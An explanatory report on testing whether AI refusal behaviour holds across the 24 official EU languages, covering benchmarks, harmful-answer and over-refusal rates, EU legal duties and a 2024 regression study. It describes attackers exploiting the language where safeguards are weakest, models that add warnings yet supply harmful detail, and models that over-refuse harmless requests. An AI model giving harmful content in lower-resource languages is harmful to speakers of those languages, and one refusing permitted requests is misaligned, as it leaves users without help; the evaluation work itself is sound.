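# Verifying that AI safety behaviour holds across the 24 official EU languages

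## What would it mean for a model to be equally safe in 24 languages?

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers train them to decline harmful requests, tell the truth and keep dangerous content out of their answers. Most of this training and most of the testing is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were exclusively in English. The European Union has 24 official languages, and a provider (the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market) normally offers the same model to speakers of all of them, but good behaviour in English does not prove that the model will behave well in another language, such as Estonian.

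"Equally safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies a behaviour, a set of prompts, a measure and a comparison. An example is the claim that, on a given set of 1,400 harmful requests, the model gives harmful answers in Slovenian at most two percentage points more often than in English.

### The languages and their speakers

The list of official languages has grown with the Union. The European Commission's *EU official languages* lists German, French, Italian and Dutch as official from 1958, with nine more languages added in 2004 and Croatian, the most recent, in 2013.

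These languages differ enormously in how much digital text is available to developers. Researchers often estimate the amount from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that uses a language detector to identify each document's primary language and publishes the percentage of documents in each. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) sorts the 24 languages into three resource levels by these percentages and lists how many people in the EU have each language as their first mother tongue.

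| Resource level | Languages and their share of Common Crawl | First-language speakers in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| High (over 1%) | English 43.79%, German 5.29%, Spanish 4.56%, French 4.22%, Italian 2.61%, Portuguese 2.12%, Dutch 1.82%, Polish 1.80%, Czech 1.03% | 336.1 million |
| Medium (0.1 to 1%) | Swedish 0.68%, Romanian 0.58%, Hungarian 0.56%, Greek 0.56%, Danish 0.45%, Slovak 0.40%, Finnish 0.35%, Bulgarian 0.30%, Croatian 0.21%, Slovenian 0.16%, Lithuanian 0.16%, Estonian 0.13% | 83.3 million |
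| Low (under 0.1%) | Latvian 0.09%, Irish 0.007%, Maltese 0.004% | 2.2 million |

The speaker numbers are based on a survey of 26,523 people in all 27 member states, which the European Commission's *Europeans and their languages* (2024) reports in full. Kanepajs and colleagues seem to have swapped two entries. They list 18.7 million speakers for Hungarian and 11.2 million for Romanian, but the survey found more native speakers of Romanian than of Hungarian. Both languages are in the medium group, so a swap would not change that group's total.

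Only 2% of the respondents had English as their mother tongue, while 19% had German. Half could hold a conversation in English, including those who learned it later. A safety test in English alone therefore covers a language that the other half of the population cannot comfortably use.

The levels are fairly stable over time. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give newer shares of 41.06% for English, 1.15% for Czech and 0.37% for Finnish, which keep all three at the same levels. The levels are less stable when the measure changes. *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a collection of training data in 50 European languages and regional varieties, bases its tiers on a different text corpus. It classes Irish, Latvian and Maltese as medium, and languages such as Faroese and Friulian as low. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani class Polish and Czech as "low-resource". Comparing results for "low-resource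 languages" across studies therefore requires checking which languages each study includes.

Web share is also an imperfect guide to how well a model handles a language. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. For the seven open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), scores rose with the amount of web text in the language, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For the two commercial models, the correlation was close to zero, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English. The games measured ability, not safety, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model will be weak in a small language.

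### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of writing. At that stage it will continue a request for a fraudulent invoice as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want.

One widely used method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The developer gives each prompt two answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built a dataset of this kind, RefusEU, with over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 EU languages. Its prompts are harmful requests, the chosen answer is always a refusal, and the rejected answer complies.

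This training gives the model a habit of refusing harmful requests but leaves its ability to answer them intact. The same researchers tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version gave harmful answers to about 3% of their English test prompts, while a version with the refusal habit removed did so for 81%. Because each training pair is in a particular language, how far the habit extends to languages with few or no pairs is an open question for each model.

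### From prompt to rate

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for labelling the answers. The tester sends each prompt to the model, labels the answer, and then calculates the share of answers that got each label. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that most used only software to label the answers, while only four relied on people alone.

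The RefusEU test set shows the mechanics. It has 100 prompts in each of 14 hazard categories, from violent crime to election fraud, and so 1,400 per language. Two guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag harmful text, label every answer. Where they disagree, a general-purpose language model acts as AI judge and settles the label. The main result for a language ℓ is its harmful-answer rate:

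H(ℓ) = harmful answers in ℓ ÷ harmful requests in ℓ

Many papers call this the attack success rate. The language gap follows from it:

G(ℓ) = H(ℓ) − H(English), on matched prompts

A positive gap means that the model is less safe in ℓ than in English, and a negative gap means that it is safer. On the RefusEU test, the ordinary Llama 70B had a harmful-answer rate of 3.29% in English, 7.43% in Slovenian and 0.36% in German, which gives gaps of +4.1 points for Slovenian and −2.9 points for German. However, the prompts are only loosely matched across languages. The researchers generated them separately in each language from the same categories and styles, so part of each gap may come from the prompts and not from the model.

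### Refusal is one behaviour of several

Benchmarks most often measure whether a model declines requests that would help someone do harm, which is also the easiest safety behaviour to count. Two other behaviours matter as much to a user.

Honesty means that the model does not assert falsehoods and admits when it does not know. Krasnodębska and colleagues' taxonomy of harms, drawn from their review, distinguishes hallucination, where a model fabricates something without malicious purpose, from disinformation, which is false content meant to deceive. Refusal prompts cannot reveal hallucination. Testers need questions with known answers, including some about the country where the language is spoken, because a model may answer accurately about German tenancy law but invent the Maltese equivalent.

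Safety also includes avoiding harm when the model answers a request. For example, a parent might ask in Lithuanian how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. The request is innocent, so a refusal would be a failure. A safe answer gives the right dose, the right warning and advice on when to call a doctor. The review's taxonomy includes the corresponding failure, expert-level advice given without the necessary qualifications or context. A model could refuse every request about weapons in Lithuanian and still get the dose wrong, and a refusal benchmark would not detect the error.

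A model can also bring its harmful-answer rate to zero by refusing everything, so testers need the over-refusal rate too, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Kanepajs and colleagues tested five leading models of 2024 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the 24 languages. They chose harmless prompts that looked harmful, so the over-refusal rates are far higher than in ordinary use. By their regression estimates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 accepted only about 1% of the harmful prompts, the best results of the five, but rejected roughly 71% and 89% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o accepted about 6% of the harmful prompts and rejected 37% of the harmless ones. Calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 safer without reporting their over-refusal rates would mislead a buyer.

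A model may give fewer harmful answers in Greek than in English because it recognises harmful requests better in Greek, or because it refuses more of everything. Only the over-refusal rate in Greek can distinguish the two. Incomprehension can also lower the harmful-answer rate, since a model that cannot follow a Maltese question will rarely answer it harmfully. Kanepajs and colleagues used a third label, "unclear", for nonsense, off-topic replies and statements that the model does not understand the language. Counting such replies as safe gives a model a better safety score when it fails to understand the question.

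A last measure is language consistency, the share of answers that come in the language of the question.

### Three standards of consistency

"Consistent" safety on these measures can mean three things. A provider could promise parity with English, so that no language does worse than English by more than a small amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which the provider has to fix before the test. It could instead promise an absolute floor of safety in every language, such as a harmful-answer rate of at most 5%, whatever the English rate is. Or it could limit how far the worst language may fall behind the average across all the languages. A fixed limit on the worst language would only repeat the floor, because if the worst language meets it, all the others do too.

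Three invented models, with harmful-answer rates in four languages, show how a model can meet one standard and fail another. The margin for parity is two percentage points, the floor allows a rate of at most 5%, and the rate in the worst language may exceed the four-language average by at most two points.

| Model | English | German | Slovenian | Maltese | Parity with English | Absolute floor | Limit on worst language |
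|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 8% | 10% | 10% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B | 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Model A is equally unsafe in every language. Model B is safer in English than in the other languages, though all of them meet the floor. With model C, Maltese speakers get five times as many harmful answers as German speakers, but parity does not reveal this because the model's English results are also mediocre.

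Parity is the natural standard for equal treatment, but it is weak alone because a provider could reach it by letting safety in English get worse. It should also apply in only one direction. There is no reason to fail the Llama model for being safer in German than in English, provided that its over-refusal rate is no higher in German. The floor is the most useful standard for an individual user, who gains nothing from learning that English speakers are at equal risk. But it is hard to set, because a rate of 5% is harder to achieve on prompts built to defeat the model than on easy ones. If the Slovenian prompts are milder than the English ones, the same floor is less demanding in Slovenian.

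The limit on the worst language exposes neglect that an average would hide, and it requires a test in every language because nobody can reliably guess which one will come last. In the dialogue games of Hakimov and colleagues, the weakest official language for all seven open-weight models was Irish or Maltese, as one would expect. For GPT-5.4 it was Romanian, at 81% of the English score, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 it was Spanish, at 83%. The researchers ran each language once and had native speakers check the game files in only six, so chance or a flaw in the translated game may partly explain either result.

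Chance is a particular problem for this standard. Suppose a model's true harmful-answer rate is 3% in all 24 languages, and a tester gives it 100 harmful prompts in each. Any given language has about a 3% chance of showing seven or more harmful answers, but the chance that at least one of the 24 will is about 53%. More often than not, then, the tester would report a "worst language" at more than twice the true rate, even though the true rate is the same in every language.

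All three standards also apply to over-refusal, honesty and harm avoidance. A provider that claims consistency should state which standard it means for each behaviour.

### Hard cases

Some answers do not fit neatly into any of these measures.

Suppose a user asks for help forging a sick note in a language where a flat "no" would be rude, and the model replies that it might be worth speaking to the doctor about the options for leave. Under the guidelines of Kanepajs and colleagues, an answer that offers alternatives counts as a rejection, but one that gives nothing useful and does not clearly refuse counts as unclear, so a judge could defend either label. Since the model never explicitly refuses, it would score as less safe in this language than in one where it refuses directly, if the test counts only explicit refusals. The harmful-answer rate avoids this problem because it depends on whether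 the model supplied harmful content, which it did not do here.

A correct refusal in English to a Slovenian question has the opposite profile, with a perfect harmful-answer rate and zero language consistency. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has this profile, and they argue that testers should report the two measures together. In the European Commission's survey, 61% of respondents in Slovenia said they could converse in English as an additional language, so a large minority might not understand why the model had turned them down. That is a nuisance for someone who wants a forged sick note, but an English refusal with an English-language helpline could be a serious failure for someone who has written about suicide. It makes sense to score the two measures separately, with the answer passing on harm and failing on service.

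Some answers open with a warning and then give the dangerous detail anyway. A single label fits these answers badly, because the warning points to "rejected" and the detail to "accepted". *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses two separate yes-or-no labels, and an answer can be positive on both. The first records whether the answer declines, deflects or puts a safety warning in place of the content. The second records whether it supplies useful content that advances the harmful aim. The second label should determine the harmful-answer rate, because a reader can skip the warning. The first is still useful for diagnosis, because a model that often gets both labels in Latvian but rarely in English has learned to sound as if it is refusing in Latvian without withholding the harmful content.

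Law is the most awkward case, because the Union has no single list of forbidden speech. Publicly insulting an object of religious worship is a crime in Poland but not in France. If a model refuses to write such an insult in Polish but writes it in French, a tester would record a language gap, even though the model may have correctly followed the law in each country. The model also can't tell which law applies from the language of a prompt. French is an official language in France, Belgium and Luxembourg. In the Commission's survey, 9% of respondents in Slovakia and 6% in Romania had Hungarian as their mother tongue. Culture adds to the difficulty. Krasnodębska and colleagues report in their review that people judge the same content as benign in one setting and harmful in another, above all in politics and religion.

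A tester can avoid this problem by comparing languages only on requests that are harmful everywhere in the Union, such as requests for help with a bank robbery or a chemical weapon. One multilingual dataset is already built around a similar division between "global" and "local" harms. Prompts about contested speech then need a separate test that states the user's country in the prompt and has an expected answer for each member state.

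## What does EU law ask providers to show, language by language?

No EU law requires a provider to show that its model is equally safe in all 24 official languages. The closest provision is one sentence in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to consider linguistic differences when they assess their own risks, and it will apply to ChatGPT from around the end of 2026. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires safety tests of the most capable models but does not specify which languages to test.

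| Provision | Whom it binds | Applies from | Content on languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | None for testing |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly providers of AI systems for listed sensitive uses or regulated products | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Paperwork in a language that its readers understand |
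| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers of systemic-risk models that sign it | July 2025 | None |
| DSA, Article 34(2) | Very large online platforms and search engines | Four months after notice of designation | Risk assessments must consider linguistic aspects |
| DSA, Article 42(2) | Very large online platforms | Four months after notice of designation | Moderation staff and accuracy by official language |
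| Charter of Fundamental Rights, Articles 21 and 22 | EU bodies, and member states when they implement EU law | December 2009 | Bans discrimination based on language; protects linguistic diversity |

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires its provider to keep technical documentation, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the authorities on request. The provider decides which evaluations to run, so a provider that tests only in English has only English results to document. Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content, and the Commission's template for it has a field for the data's linguistic characteristics. This field shows which languages the model learned from, but not how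 safely it behaves in them.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and mitigate "systemic risks at Union level".

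The phrase "at Union level" could be used to argue for or against requiring evidence in each language. A provider that has tested in only one language has arguably not assessed risks across a Union with 24 official languages. But the phrase could also refer to the size of the risk, so a failure that affects only speakers of one small language might not count as a risk at Union level.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand information, require access to a model, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

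The Commission's power to evaluate models matters most for languages. Under Article 92, the Commission can test a systemic-risk model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it is investigating systemic risks. Nothing limits these tests to the languages the provider chose, so the Commission could run them in Maltese. A gap between the Maltese and English results would be an infringement only if the Commission could link it to a duty the provider had breached, such as the duty to mitigate a systemic risk.

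### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider of the finished system, which may have built it on another company's model.

The Act's explicit language rules for these systems cover documents. The provider must translate the declaration of conformity, in which it states that the system complies with the Act, into a language the national authorities can easily understand. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must also give it the supporting documents in an official EU language that the member state has indicated. A recital adds that the instructions for use should be in a language the system's users can easily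 understand. A provider could meet these requirements for Finnish without testing the system in that language.

Two other provisions come closer to a duty to test in the right language. Article 10 requires training and testing data to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose requires. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit this purpose. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applications written in Finnish would struggle to defend a test set in English. But the duty would depend on the intended purpose, so a provider that sells the tool only in Finland would not have to test it in the other 23 languages.

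These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, most conversations with a general chatbot will remain outside the high-risk rules. The parent who asks in Lithuanian about paracetamol, for example, is using a general assistant that its provider did not place on the market as a medical device.

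### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice to show how they meet Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten safety and security commitments for systemic-risk models in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

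Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, evaluate the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The 40-page chapter does not mention languages. It requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", where a modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or audio, so Estonian text and English text are the same modality.

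The quality rules are more promising. They require evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting. The Code suggests demonstrating it with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real difference), and controls for confounding variables. External validity means the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Providers can show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world and how diverse the test conditions are.

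These are examples, not a checklist. The Code does not set a sample size or a maximum acceptable difference between groups of users. The example qualifications it lists for evaluation teams include a doctorate or three years of relevant work experience, but not knowledge of the language being tested.

### Does the Code imply testing in many languages?

A regulator could still argue that the Code's general rules make multilingual testing necessary. The argument has five premises:

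1. Evaluation results must be a reliable guide to how the model behaves in real use.
2. Evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", meaning that they must be as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the people who would exploit it. They must also match the model's expected use context.
3. People who want to misuse a model can write in any language they know, or use a free translation tool for others. A provider that offers its model across the EU should also expect ordinary users to write in all the official languages.
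4. If the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard such as refusal training, the provider must test that safeguard with corresponding breadth and depth, including under adversarial pressure.
5. A safeguard can work less well in one language than in another.

English tests alone would therefore not be enough to show that a safeguard works. The provider would have to test it in other languages or give evidence that English is a good proxy for them.

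The first, second and fourth premises come from the Code. The fifth is an empirical claim, and Llama's gap between Slovenian and English on the RefusEU test illustrates it. A provider would need results in other languages to know whether its own model has such a gap.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because elicitation aims to discover the most that a model can do. If a model explains a dangerous procedure best in English, an English test measures that capability better than an Estonian one, and a criminal who reads only Estonian can translate the answer. Testing in English is therefore often enough to measure capability. In addition, the Code's examples of a use context cover only the software around the model and the tools it can use, not the people who will use the model or the languages they speak.

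Safeguards work the other way round, because an attacker can choose the language in which they are weakest. This makes the fourth premise the most important one, but that premise does not single out the EU's official languages. An attacker could write in Zulu as easily as in Latvian, so the premise supports searching for weak languages anywhere in the world. It gives no special reason to test Danish if Danish is unlikely to be one of them.

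The Code lists four specified systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation, which includes "targeting large populations" through persuasion or deception, differs from the other three because both the capability and the safeguards need tests in the languages of the likely targets. A campaign aimed at Hungarian voters has to be in Hungarian, and a test of how persuasive a model is in English is weak evidence of how persuasive it would be in Hungarian.

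### The reply from proportionality

A provider can reasonably argue that the Code does not require tests in all 24 languages. The Code's recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation. One states that the level of scrutiny "should be proportionate to the risks", and another tells signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Testing four specified risks in 24 languages would mean 96 combinations of risk and language, many of which might add little to what the provider already knows.

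The definition of systemic risk also excludes much of what matters to ordinary users. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A wrong paracetamol dose in Lithuanian probably does not meet the first condition, because much weaker models make the same mistake. Refusing harmless requests in Greek, or responding to Slovenian questions with refusals in English, would also be hard to fit under the definition.

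Samwald and colleagues, however, require signatories to list possible risks beyond the four specified ones, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health and to non-discrimination. They also name "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability" as possible sources of systemic risk. A large failure in how a widely used model responds to suicidal users in several languages could therefore be part of the analysis, provided that it meets the definition of systemic risk.

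The proportionality defence is strongest when a provider does not depend on the safeguard. Suppose it justifies releasing a model on the grounds that the model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon, whatever the user asks. The Code ties how broadly a safeguard is tested to how much the release decision depends on it, so there would be little reason to test refusals of such requests in 24 languages. The defence is much weaker if the provider admits that the model has the capability and relies on refusals to contain it. Using a filter instead of refusals leaves the same problem, because the filter also has to recognise harmful requests in languages such as Latvian.

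On balance, the Code supports a limited duty. A signatory that relies on refusals or filters should test them in some languages where they are likely to be weak, test for manipulation in the languages of likely targets, and explain why it chose those languages. A duty to cover all 24 languages is hard to derive from the text. A signatory could also allow for untested languages in the safety margin that the Code requires, but without any results it would be guessing how large the margin should be.

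The AI Office can at least find out which languages a signatory tested. The Model Report must describe the tests, the scoring and all the relevant results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A signatory must update the report if new developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations". A published study that found a serious safety gap in Romanian could do this if the provider had relied on English results.

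### Linguistic aspects under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is more explicit. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Under Article 34, their providers must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, Article 34(2) requires the assessment to "take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one member state.

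With that addition, a provider cannot dismiss a risk merely because it arises only in Malta, an objection available under the Code. The DSA's list of risks is also broader, covering illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public health, as well as "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The paracetamol answer and the response to a suicidal user are difficult to bring under the Code, but both could fall under that last category if the failures were serious and common enough to amount to a systemic risk.

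The duty to "take into account" is still modest. Article 34(2) does not require a test in each language or a minimum level of safety, and it leaves the method to the provider. A provider could argue that it is enough to describe its weaker languages in writing, without reporting how often its system gives harmful answers. The assessment must be "diligent" but also proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

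Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation of the risks that the provider has identified, and its examples include testing and adapting algorithmic systems. If an assessment found that a chatbot handled questions about self-harm badly in Lithuanian, the provider would have to act on the problem as well as record it. The provider must also keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. An independent auditor checks compliance every year.

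### Reporting by official language

Article 42(2) is the only provision here that requires figures for each language. Providers of very large online platforms must publish the number of people who moderate content, their linguistic expertise, and indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation "broken down by each official language of the Member States" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

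*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turned this into a set of templates, which providers have had to follow for content moderation since 1 July 2025. Platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated tools. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the tool caught. The template has a row for each language, so readers could see, for example, that a tool caught most hate speech in German but little in Croatian. Moderators count towards a language only if they understand it at level B2 (upper intermediate) or above. Someone with that level in German, French and English counts once under each language but only once in the total.

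These figures are still not evidence that a chatbot is safe. Content moderation under the DSA covers material that users provide, such as posts and videos, but a model's answer comes from the service itself. The template has no row for harmful answers or over-refusal.

Article 42(2) also does not bind search engines. Its opening words mention only "providers of very large online platforms", while the paragraphs on either side, which cover publication dates and user numbers, mention search engines as well. The difference therefore looks deliberate, and the Commission's templates follow it. Their rows on moderators by language apply only to very large platforms, while their rows on users in each member state apply to both. Search engines must still report on the accuracy of any automated moderation, but Article 42(2) does not require them to split those results by language.

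### What the ChatGPT designation covers

This distinction became important on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT's declared average of 159.1 million monthly EU users is more than three times the threshold (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). ChatGPT's provider, OpenAI, therefore has to assess linguistic aspects under Article 34(2) but does not have to publish the language figures in Article 42(2). It does have to publish its user numbers for each member state, which will show roughly how many people in Slovenia or Malta are exposed to any weakness in ChatGPT's safety behaviour in their language.

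ChatGPT was not obviously a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because it composes an answer, whereas a search engine traditionally returns links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the Commission's decision that classification should depend on what a service does, and that ChatGPT should count as a search engine. The DSA's definition supports this, since it covers services that search the web and return results "in any format". The European Commission took a similar view. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it can answer questions by searching the web, among other things.

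It is less clear whether the risk assessment covers every ChatGPT conversation, because many harmful requests involve no web search. However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, and Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The natural reading is that the assessment includes the underlying model and its refusals. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that only the Commission's supervision will answer many of the questions about the designation.

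The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service, not to every product that uses OpenAI's models. An assistant that a Croatian bank builds on the same model does not become a very large search engine. Nor does the designation cover rival chatbots, though some may fall under the DSA as part of another designated service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, "as Grok is". Such a network would have to report the language figures in Article 42(2) for its moderation of users' posts.

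OpenAI had four months from notification to comply and submit its first risk assessment, a deadline the Commission gives as January 2027. The public may wait much longer to see the assessment, because Article 42(4) lets a provider publish the results up to three months after it receives the audit report. The first platforms to come under these rules, in August 2023, mostly published theirs in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first results would appear around spring 2028, and it could remove confidential information from the public version.

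### The Charter and private companies

Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, prohibits discrimination on grounds including language, and Article 22 requires the Union to respect "cultural, religious and linguistic diversity". A Maltese speaker who received more dangerous advice than an English speaker might seem to have a direct claim against the provider.

The claim would be difficult. Article 51 addresses the Charter to EU bodies, and to member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice has allowed individuals to rely on Article 21 against private parties in some cases, such as *Egenberger* (2018), where a job applicant alleged religious discrimination by a church organisation. But an EU directive already prohibited religious discrimination in employment, and no EU equality directive lists language as a protected ground. A claimant might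 argue that worse service in a language is indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, which EU law prohibits in access to services, but would have to prove the link between language and ethnic origin. Article 22 is even less useful in a private dispute, since its duty falls on the Union.

The Charter has more influence through the DSA. Article 34(1)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), as reproduced by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, requires risk assessments to cover negative effects on "non-discrimination enshrined in Article 21 of the Charter". Very large services therefore have to consider discrimination by language, even though a user might not be able to sue them for it. The provision does not mention Article 22.

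### Enforcement and guidance up to December 2026

The Commission has already used the DSA's language provisions against social media platforms. In May 2024 it sent X a request for information after the company's transparency report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and its coverage of EU languages from 11 to seven. The Commission could ask about these specific cuts because Article 42(2) required X to report the figures. No equivalent figures will be available for ChatGPT unless OpenAI publishes them voluntarily or the Commission demands them.

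In December 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian presidential election, partly to examine whether it had mitigated risks linked to regional and linguistic aspects of national elections, a question that echoes the wording of Article 34(2). In its election guidelines of the same year, the Commission also recommended that very large platforms and search engines have moderation staff with local language skills. These measures concern elections and user content, but they show that the Commission regards language coverage as part of risk management.

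No known enforcement decision or guideline under the AI Act specifies which languages a safety evaluation should cover. The Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four months by early December 2026. The AI Office could settle much of the argument about the Code by publishing guidance on the Act, because the Code requires signatories to interpret its safety chapter in line with any such guidance.

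## How large are the measured differences in refusal between EU languages?

The case for testing beyond English under the Code of Practice depends on whether a safeguard can work less well in one language than in another. Researchers have confirmed that this happens in some models. In a 2024 study of all 24 official languages, two of the five models gave more harmful answers in languages with less web text. Their estimated harmful-answer rates rose from about 4% in English to 13% and 18% in Maltese. The other three showed no clear trend. A much larger test in five major languages found overall gaps of a few percentage points, but gaps of more than 30 points on particular topics. Providers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and there is much less evidence about the current ones.

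### The 24-language test of 2024

Kanepajs and colleagues randomly drew 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an English dataset for measuring over-refusal. They translated the prompts into the other 23 official EU languages with Google Translate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the answers.

They then tested whether the results changed with the amount of web text in a language. For this they used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an outcome depends on another quantity and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1:

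P(harmful answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ ln s))

Here s is the language's share of Common Crawl in percent. The intercept β₀ gives the harmful-answer rate for a language with a share of exactly 1%, because ln 1 is zero. For GPT-4o, β₀ is −2.71, which corresponds to a rate of 6.2%. A negative slope β₁ means the rate is higher in languages with less web text.

| Model | β₀ | β₁ | Adjusted p-value | Odds ratio for a tenfold drop in web text |
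|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.53 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | −2.71 | −0.15 | below 0.001 | 1.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.60 | −0.10 | 0.369 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.33 | −0.10 | 0.367 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −3.07 | +0.06 | 0.369 | 0.87 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least as strong as the one measured if web text made no difference. The researchers adjusted it upwards because running several tests makes a false positive more likely. Only Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o show trends that chance is unlikely to explain.

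The last column gives the factor by which a tenfold drop in web text multiplies the odds of a harmful answer (the number of harmful answers divided by the number of other answers). Such a drop lowers ln s by 2.303, so the factor is e^(−2.303 × β₁), which is 1.41 for GPT-4o.

This conversion assumes a natural logarithm. Kanepajs and colleagues do not state the base, but their p-values fit this one. With base 10, GPT-4o's odds ratio would be only 1.16, and its slope would be about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.1.

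GPT-4o's odds of giving a harmful answer rise by a factor of 1.41 for each tenfold drop in a language's web text. English has about 10,000 times as much web text as Maltese, or four tenfold steps, so the odds roughly quadruple between the two. The fitted rate of harmful answers rises from 3.6% in English to 13% in Maltese for GPT-4o, and from 3.7% to 18% for Mistral Large 2. The differences are much smaller between languages with more web text. GPT-4o's fitted rate is 4.9% in German and 7.0% in Danish.

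These rates are points on a fitted curve, and the actual rate in any one language could be well above or below it. As one check, GPT-4o accepted 19 of a larger set of 256 harmful prompts in Latvian, or 7.4%, compared with 8.7% on the curve. A native speaker read the 19 prompts and found that two of them, about a tenth, had become harmless in translation, so accepting them was not a safety failure.

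The slopes also depend heavily on a few languages. Irish and Maltese, which have far less web text than the rest, account for about 45% of the variation in ln s, and English accounts for another 21%. The regression mostly compares English with two very small languages, so it is weak evidence about others, such as Slovak and Swedish. In a second regression, which treated each language as a single observation, the slopes were again significant only for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 (adjusted p = 0.011 and 0.001).

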